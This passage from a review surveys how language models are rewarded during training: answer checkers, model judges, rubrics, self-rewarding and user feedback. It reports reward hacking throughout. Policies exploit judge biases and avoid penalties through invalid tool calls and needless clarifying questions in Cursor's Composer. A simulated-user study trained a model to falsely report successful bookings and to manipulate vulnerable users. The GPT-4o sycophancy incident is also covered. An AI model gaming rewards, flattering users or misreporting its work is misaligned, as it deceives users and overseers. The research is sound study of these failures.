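The simplest fix for an overly strict answer checker is to add a second checker. TinyV sends only the rejected answers to a small language model, which can overturn the rejection. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points with 6 percent more time per training step. Another team combined rules with a model and gained 2.3 points with 25.7 percent more time. A third checker was far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed set of answers but added only 0.8 points when used for training. This fits the theory that once J is fairly high and the errors are random, a better checker mainly speeds up learning. Using a model as the second checker also introduces the model's own errors, which tend to be false positives.

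Cai and colleagues leave the checker as it is and correct for its known error rates. One method replaces each reward r with

(r − f) / J

In the worked example, a reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. Correct attempts then average 1 (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14) and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The corrected value has to replace GRPO's advantage, not its reward, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel the correction exactly. The correction also becomes unstable when J, the divisor, is small.

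Their other method needs only the false negative rate, m. It gives rewarded attempts a weight of m and refused ones m − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. Correct attempts then average 0 and wrong ones average −J, so training works entirely by making wrong attempts less likely. A small model can estimate m during training by rechecking some refused attempts.

With real checkers, these corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. They assume one error rate for all correct attempts and another for all wrong attempts. When labels were drawn from the model's own mistakes, the second method failed even though Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. They also tried five improved algorithms with half of the labels wrong, but none did clearly better than ordinary GRPO, and only correcting the labels helped.

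Weak test suites need new tests, but those tests often reject correct fixes. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches, then ran each test on the real fix. Of the tests that gave a clear result, 61.9 percent rejected the real fix, so they would have replaced a false positive with a false negative. In one run without that check, a model judge reported that seven of eight weak tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan later applied the check to the training data of the open coding agent and obtained working tests against 290 of 324 wrong fixes. Nobody has yet trained a model on the repaired tasks to measure the gain.

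Tests can still contain errors after extensive manual repair. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or discarding 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version and found that the tests for 23 of them still accepted a wrong patch.

Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker for some training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to keep accuracy from levelling off early. Preventing the "python" collapse required it for one step in two, which would be expensive wherever the perfect checker is a person. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work, so a developer who later removed the perfect checker would still have a policy that had learned to use the trigger.

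In their review, Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. They also found audits of the graders used for agents that work through many steps with tools, but no studies of how those graders' errors affect training.

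## Model judges and rubrics for open-ended work, 2022 to 2026

Answer keys and test suites are little use when a patient asks whether to stop taking a medicine, because a good reply can take many forms and its quality has several parts. To get a reward for such work, developers can pay people to compare responses or have a second language model, called a judge, grade them. Judges began to replace some human raters in 2022. By 2025, developers were also giving judges rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that break one hard question about quality into many smaller ones.

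### AI labels in place of human labels

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) set the pattern for using model judges in training. It used 16 short principles about avoiding harm, in two stages. In the first, a model answered a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply, criticised its answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt, A and B, and a judge model compared them against a principle. The judge's probabilities for choosing A or B became the label, so an 80 percent probability for A gave A a label of 0.8. A reward model trained on these labels and on human comparisons for helpfulness then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

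Crowdworkers compared the model trained on AI labels with models that Anthropic had trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They found it less harmful at a similar level of helpfulness, and it avoided fewer questions. Too much training produced an early case of reward hacking, in which the model scolded users or added the same comforting phrases to most of its replies.

In *RLAIF* (2023), short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made a more direct comparison by training one summarisation policy on human labels and another on a judge's labels. Human evaluators compared each policy with a baseline trained only to imitate human summaries, and preferred the first policy 73 percent of the time and the second 71 percent. When they compared the two policies directly, they split evenly. The researchers estimated that AI labels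 cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Pan and colleagues list two common biases in judges, a preference for their own writing and a preference for whichever response comes first or last. Lee and colleagues dealt with the order effect by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

Summaries are short, and a judge can check one against the original post. The even split therefore doesn't show that AI labels would match a doctor's on a medical question.

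### Rubrics as rewards

A preference between two responses doesn't record what was good about the winner. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI instead gave every training question its own rubric. A strong model wrote the criteria and marked each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge checked the policy's responses against them, and GRPO used the result as the reward. The rubrics were better when the model that wrote them could see a good reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on such rubrics scored 35.9 on OpenAI's HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for policies trained on rubrics written without a reference answer.

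HealthBench, also from 2025, is a test built the same way. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each of its 5,000 health conversations, and a model grades responses against them, adding points for good content and deducting points for faults. Because physicians wrote the criteria, researchers often use HealthBench to check policies trained on machine-written rubrics.

In *RLBFF* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Zeng and colleagues take their criteria from people's written comments. They turn a comment on a piece of code, for example, into a principle with a yes-or-no answer, such as "code readability: no". They then train a reward model to decide whether a response satisfies a given principle. With the same amount of data, the reward model did better on reward-model benchmarks than Bradley–Terry models, and users can choose which principles it applies. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this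 method matched or beat OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on three chat benchmarks. Those benchmarks are also graded by model judges, so the result partly shows that one model judge agrees with another.

### One medical answer, from criteria to score

Suppose a user writes that their 62-year-old father has had chest pressure for 20 minutes and is sweating, but thinks it is indigestion. The policy's answer explains that heart attacks can feel like indigestion, lists breathlessness and arm pain as other warning signs, suggests an aspirin, and recommends calling an ambulance if the pain gets worse.

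A common formula, used by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives desirable criteria positive weights and faults negative ones:

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) / (sum of the sizes of all weights)

The table applies it to this answer and to a much shorter one, "Call an ambulance now". The rubric and weights are invented for illustration.

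| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, careful judge | Long answer, lenient judge | Short answer, careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the family to call an ambulance at once | +10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Suggests aspirin and says who should not take it | +5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains that a heart attack can feel like indigestion | +3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Lists other warning signs | +2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Suggests waiting to see if an antacid helps | −5 | 5 (avoided) | 5 (avoided) | 5 (avoided) |
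| Reward | | 10/25 = 0.40 | 15/25 = 0.60 | 15/25 = 0.60 |

The careful judge scores the short answer well above the long one. The lenient judge gives the long answer credit for the aspirin even though it doesn't warn against taking it, and this one mistake gives the long, dangerous answer the same score as the short, safe one. If the lenient judge also accepted the conditional advice about an ambulance, the long answer would score a perfect 1.

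Even a careful judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. If the long answer had also claimed that aspirin cures heart attacks, its score would still be 0.40, because no criterion covers false claims. If it had given the correct ambulance advice only at the end of three screens of text, it would still have received all ten points for that advice.

### When the judge misapplies a criterion

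Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two faults. To study judges' mistakes, they compared several judges with the majority vote of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The figures are percentages of all the criteria the judges checked.

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
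| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

The paper calls these figures false positive and false negative rates, and Gupta and Joshi repeat two of the pairs under those names. But each pair and the judge's agreement rate add up to 100 percent, so the figures must be shares of all verdicts. The share of unmet criteria that a judge wrongly marks as met is higher. If 30 percent of the criteria were met, GPT-4o-mini's 10.3 percent in medicine would equal about 15 percent of the unmet criteria.

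The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and once with the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the strong judge. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly credited since the last check were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. The share rose about as much under the weak judge for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

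The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the policy isn't learning to exploit the judge. Suppose a judge wrongly credits 100 new criteria at every check. If the policy also learns to meet 150 new criteria by an early check but only 50 more by a later one, the wrong share rises from 40 to 67 percent, even though the judge makes the same number of mistakes. The HealthBench scores are better evidence that the weak judge harmed training. The medical policy trained with that judge reached its highest score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the judge's reward was still rising. With the strong judge, the score improved until the end of training.

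The most common mistake, as in the aspirin example, was giving credit when a criterion required two things and the response supplied only one. This made up 32.9 percent of the 53,447 wrong credits. In another 21.1 percent, the response was on the right topic but did not meet the criterion. Judges also credited claims that a response implied but never made. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria before training might therefore reduce errors, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

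Some judges also give credit to responses for claiming to be correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies that gained credit this way. As a check, the paper regraded the responses with a judge that had to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A program can easily check these quotations against the response, but a match shows only that the response contains the quoted text.

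Other experiments suggest that policies find some biases sooner than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The paper reports experiments with eight biases planted in judges. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies began to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to find biases that were less closely tied to the task. Some judges will also approve an otherwise empty or meaningless response if it contains a few specific characters, and a policy can discover such tricks during training.

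A developer can watch for exploitation by grading with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes checking the policy every 20 steps on unfamiliar tasks, both with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge always scores 0.05 too high, that error doesn't change the gap between the two judges' scores over time, so a widening gap points to something the policy has learned. The stronger judge can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained with judges that reason before answering learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used for checking. Those policies won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

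Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the developer measures how much less probable the same answers become when the rubric is hidden. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, this measure closely followed the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, the measure stopped improving midway through training, which would have been a sign to stop the run.

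### When the rubric lists the wrong criteria

To test the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from before and after training with the strong medical judge. When given the rubric, the models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without it they preferred the answer from before training on 78.4 percent.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics had encouraged this, because criteria that a response could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors and other faults carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and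 fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the second. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The physicians who wrote HealthBench had the same difficulty, and 76.1 percent of the benchmark's weight is for things an answer should include. Answers can therefore get worse while their HealthBench score rises, and the rubric-free panel preferred the untrained policy's answers on HealthBench too.

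The graders without a rubric were also models, and no doctor confirmed their preference. But model judges tend to favour long answers, so bias probably doesn't explain why they preferred the short ones. The researchers trained only one policy for each setting and did not test whether changing the weights would help, so their explanation for the decline rests on correlation. Using a strong medical judge instead of a weak one reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95.

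*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up points across criteria. In one of its examples, a response to a medical emergency first mentions calling 911 after 2,165 characters, yet earns a good score by meeting many minor criteria. Rubric scores rose during training, but the answers became worse than the untrained model's on criteria from physicians that were not used in training. The researchers then grouped the same criteria without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none.

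Missing criteria may account for part of the two thirds of the loss that this leaves unexplained. In the method the paper proposes, each group of criteria also has a named failure, and a response that commits it gets no credit for the group. But grouping makes credit harder to get. If a response has an independent 70 percent chance of meeting each of four criteria, it has only a 24 percent chance of meeting all four. More of a policy's early attempts would then get no reward, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a set of attempts with equal rewards.

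A rubric also stops distinguishing between responses when they all get full marks. In one run described in *OPD Before RL*, all eight responses got full marks for 41.2 percent of prompts. Someone would have to write new, harder criteria to restore a difference in scores.

Leaving criteria out of a rubric does less harm than negating them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which omitting criteria lowered the trained policy's score gradually, while negating them cut it from 23.4 to 2.9.

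### Judging work that experts find hard

Judges have more trouble where experts are unsure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals separately, discussed it in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and gave scores at least two points apart.

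The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice 60 percent of the time, and the worst about 41 percent. Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement at 77 percent. They took a score for each proposal from the two researchers who had not been part of that discussion, and checked whether the scores ranked the proposals in the same order as the researcher's choice. The two scores could come from different people, but on the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

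The cases in *TASTE* are the clearest ones, left after discussion and filtering. Before those steps, researchers agreed with each other 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that only the people had discussed their judgments. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that people had spent about ten minutes per proposal, which is little time to form a considered opinion.

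With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance. Random guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent about 19 times in 20, so scores in that range are weak evidence of which model judges better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. This suggests that being good at agents' tasks does not by itself make a model a good judge of research proposals.

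The models made a systematic error by often judging proposals on how well they answered the original question, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and its overall 60 percent come from the same test, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question. Baig and colleagues found that hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A policy trained against such a judge would probably learn to restate the question. More reasoning effort raised Fable 5's score from 48 percent at the low setting to 60 percent at the maximum, but it helped no other model consistently.

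Judges do better when they can check the work against a record. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems from physics, chemistry and related fields, and used GPT-6 Astra to grade the 135 resulting papers. Inc. Russia reports that human scientists always agreed with the judge's verdicts on the direction of the research, and agreed on scientific quality in about two thirds of cases. The judge found many papers that described work the system had not done or gave figures that conflicted with the system's logs. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine systems tested, and it came first. A preference for its own writing could have helped it.

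Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on single rubric criteria. On the harder half of the disputed criteria, the judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65 to 84.81 percent, where guessing gives 50 percent. In another study, judges that were right at most 81 percent of the time made a policy worse than it was before training, while those right at least 92 percent of the time improved it. The judges in this second study had reference answers to compare with, so the same thresholds may not hold for rubrics.

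### Rewards a model gives itself

Some researchers use no outside grader. In the simplest method, the policy answers a question many times, and attempts that match the most common answer earn a reward.

Rewarding attempts that match the majority answer works better at first than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi report that early in one training run, only 37 percent of the majority answers were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a hard problem and all are wrong. If two give 15 and the other six each give a different answer, 15 becomes the answer key. Two attempts are wrongly rewarded, but the other six correctly get nothing, so 75 percent of the rewards are right. The wrong rewards do little harm, because the policy could not solve the problem anyway. Where most attempts are correct, training makes the policy more consistent.

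Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 in this way, training on the test's questions without the answers. Some of the gain may not be new skill, because the same model also improved with random rewards and its earlier training data may have included such problems.

Rewarding the most common answer causes trouble when the correct answer is in the minority. If three attempts are correct and four share a mistake, training makes the mistake more common and the correct answer rarer. Eventually all the attempts agree and earn the highest possible reward, whether or not they are right. In one study that pooled three models, the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and learned to solve 0.7 percent, although average accuracy on a single try held steady or rose.

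When a model is trained on rewards computed from its own outputs, longer training on large sets of problems ends in collapse. One group tried several such rewards, and training collapsed with all of them by roughly step 1,000, even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another team's experiment, accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent.

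A little outside checking prevents most of this. One team accepted the majority answer only if Lean could verify a proof of it, and three models then had almost the same average scores as with true answer keys (35.40 against 35.56 for one of them). Another team obtained correct answers for 20 percent of the problems. This prevented collapse when the team chose the problems carefully, but not when it chose them at random, presumably because the majority is already right on many randomly chosen problems. Even a poor checker can help. Answers that one tool confirmed were right only 25 to 39 percent of the time, yet giving them more weight in the vote beat plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although discarding the unconfirmed answers made results worse.

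A related method keeps the reference answer but needs no program or judge to compare it with the response. The policy writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. On general questions, this reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a rule-based checker and 69 percent for a model-based one. The reward is too low for correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

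### The case for judges

The most obvious arguments for model judges are speed and price. A judge can grade thousands of responses during training, in subjects with no answer key, and a developer can read its written criteria to see what is being rewarded. If a policy starts adding disclaimers everywhere, the developer can find the criterion that rewards them and change it, which is hard to do when a reward model gives only a single number. Gupta and Joshi also cite a judge with a checklist that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but produced better policies when used for training.

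Model judges are often wrong, but so are people. Mahmoud and colleagues found that each of the three models on their panel agreed with human experts on medical and science criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. This comparison somewhat overstates how reliable judges are for training. Different raters make different mistakes, which partly cancel, while a single judge repeats its own mistakes, which the policy being trained can learn to exploit. Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because models tend to fail on the same responses. One study estimated that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

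Feedback from a model judge can train a policy to write better answers than the judge could, because it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. A rubric can also add knowledge the judge lacks, from a physician or a reference answer. But the judge's advantage can shrink as the policy improves. In one test of judges without reference answers, the share of wrong responses that a judge caught fell from 68 to 17 percent as stronger models wrote the responses.

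The case for using model judges is therefore strongest where the criteria are concrete, the judge has the evidence it needs, and people regularly check its verdicts on the policy's latest work. For research proposals, where experts agreed only after discussion, more grading by the same models would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

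## What users do as a training signal, 2025 to 2026

People judge a language model as they use it. They tap a thumbs-up, complain, rephrase their request, or copy the code into their project and leave. Unlike a judge model, they know what they wanted, and the developer of a popular product can collect far more of their reactions than it could buy from raters. Websites have long used clicks and likes to tune their recommendations, and in 2025 and 2026 several companies described training language models in a similar way.

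### Ratings and other reactions

Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a heart. Developers can use the rating almost directly as a reward, for example +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, or train a reward model to predict it.

Implicit feedback is evidence of quality that developers infer from what users do for their own reasons. Someone has to decide what each action means. A program can check whether a suggested edit is still in the file an hour later, but recognising "no, the other column" as a complaint requires a language model.

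Most users see only one response to each prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs two responses to the same prompt, and GRPO needs a group of them, so neither fits this data directly. Developers instead use methods that learn from single responses marked good or bad.

| What the user does | Usual reading | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Taps a thumbs-up or a heart | The answer was good | It was flattering, or ended the chat warmly |
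| Asks again in other words | The answer missed the point | The first question was unclear |
| Keeps a suggested edit | The edit was correct | The user didn't check it |
| Leaves | None | The answer was complete, or the user gave up |

### Who answers, and what silence means

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes training on the hearts that people can give to messages from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1 percent of messages received one. The researchers collected a million examples, including extra responses with hearts so that these made up 10 percent of the total. They labelled each response 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, and trained a reward model to predict the label.

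A label of 0 therefore covers both bad answers and good ones whose readers didn't react. This is harmless only if satisfied users are equally likely to tap the heart whatever the conversation is about. Suppose a warm goodbye and a correct answer about tax each please 80 percent of users. If one pleased user in 400 taps the heart after the goodbye and one in 1,600 after the tax answer, the heart rates are 0.2 and 0.05 percent. The reward model will learn that the goodbye is four times as likely to earn a heart, though both pleased the same share of users.

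At Meta, heart reactions clustered in conversations involving companionship, recommendations or personal writing, and people often used them to close a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the heart reward and fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the 0.1 version got 9.7 percent more hearts than the version with no heart reward, and the 0.3 version got 28 percent more. Their scores from the helpfulness reward model were 4 and 16 percent lower. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent in the 0.1 version and 2.8 percent in the 0.3 version, which sometimes produced a goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts produced about half as many follow-up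 questions as the version with no heart reward.

The reward model predicted users' hearts very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot that hadn't been trained on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request.

Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Giving hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8 percent higher odds of staying. However, people who already like a product may both tap hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that a chatbot that gets more hearts will keep more users.

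Praise can also come from people whose goals the developer doesn't share. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chats. In one, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get round the model's safety rules, and users praised the model for going along. Praise was rare, and complaints were much more common, especially late in long conversations.

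### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on ratings involved ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to reduce the problem, and the next day it began rolling back to the previous version. The rollback took about a day.

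In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

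A new reward can do this without any fault in the old one. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the ratings reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If training adds the two with a weight of w on the ratings, the flattering reply wins when

0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.3w

which is true for any w above one third. The primary reward still prefers the frank reply, but it no longer decides the result.

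OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good. Its automatic evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they relied partly on the same kind of feedback that the new reward had trained the model to elicit, and could hardly reveal that this feedback was misleading.

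Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, the company added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This is difficult because long-term satisfaction can only be measured late and is hard to trace to any one response. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users stay, are much harder to model than heart reactions.

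OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of past chats, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account includes results from a training run without the ratings, so the size of the ratings' effect is unknown.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

An experiment published five months before the update gives cleaner evidence of what models can learn from user ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Llama model with ordinary safety training and had other language models play its users and rate the conversations. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated the process.

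In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

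In another task, users asked for support with a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. When only 2 percent of the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others sensible advice. So few are enough because targeting them still raises the average reward. Suppose encouragement gains one point with the 2 percent and loses one with everyone else. Encouraging everybody changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while encouraging only the users who like it changes it by +0.02, the most any strategy can gain. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will grade it.

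Standard tests mostly missed the damage. With 2 percent of users vulnerable, the trained model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data.

No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The descriptions of vulnerable users also implied that they were gullible, although the result held when the researchers removed those hints. The booking task depends less on such details, because anyone who can't see an error will be happier, for a while, to hear that there wasn't one.

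### Cursor Tab

Training on users' behaviour can work well when the recorded action is close to what the developer wants. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Bad suggestions interrupt programmers, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

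Jain illustrates the reward with simple numbers: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25 percent. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance has an expected reward of +0.15 and one with a 10 percent chance has −0.15, so the model does better by not showing the second. At this threshold, three rejections cancel one acceptance. To set any other threshold t, a developer can give a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection, which makes the expected reward p − t. A higher t treats bad suggestions as more annoying.

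Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more. A reward for acceptance alone might favour tiny, obvious completions, such as a closing bracket.

According to Cursor, the new model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one and has a 28 percent higher accept rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the model improved mainly by leaving out suggestions that people didn't want, because the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now see 790 and accept 303, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

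The method needs on-policy data, and the only way to get it is to give each new version to users and watch what they do. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments, but the person directing the agent is hard to simulate, and training on live use removes the need to. One cycle works as follows:

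1. Cursor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Its software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch anything that has got worse.
5. If the results are good, users get the new version and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or nearly on-policy. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

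Cursor reported that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response time fell by 10.3 percent. The company doesn't state how many users took part or how certain the figures are. The three results may also not be independent, since people who wait less may complain less.

Composer learned two ways to cheat. The first arose because Cursor was discarding examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. An invalid call therefore brought no penalty, and Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail the task. Suppose a good result earns +1 and a bad one −1. On a task with a 20 percent chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 from an invalid call. Cursor fixed this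 by counting invalid calls as bad results.

The second trick was to ask clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so asking a question let it avoid the risk of a bad edit. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but Composer was using them to put off risky edits, and the rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Both tricks depended on an option that carried no penalty. That kind of option teaches Tab to stay quiet when it has no good suggestion, but it let Composer avoid work that users had asked it to do.

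Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, because people who need their work done won't tolerate it. They write that every attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". Their examples support this only partly. Cursor's staff caught the excessive questions by watching a chart of editing rates, and Jackson and colleagues don't credit users with exposing the broken calls either. Both problems had presumably annoyed users, but the reward didn't reflect that.

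The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want. Users will object to an agent that does nothing, but they are less likely to object to flattery, a hidden security flaw or a false report of success. Early ratings of the GPT-4o update, which flattered users, were good. Live users can therefore help catch hacks that get in their way, but they are a weak check on hacks they enjoy or can't see.

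### Turning replies into corrections

Cursor's rewards reduce a user's reaction to a number, which loses most of what a complaint contains. A user who writes "you should have checked the file first" is saying both that the answer was wrong and what the model should have done. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training system that uses both. The system can train the model behind OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own devices, while they use it.

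After each user reply, a judge model reads the reply and the agent's last action before it. The judge votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the reply contains a usable correction, the judge also writes a short hint, such as "check the file before answering".

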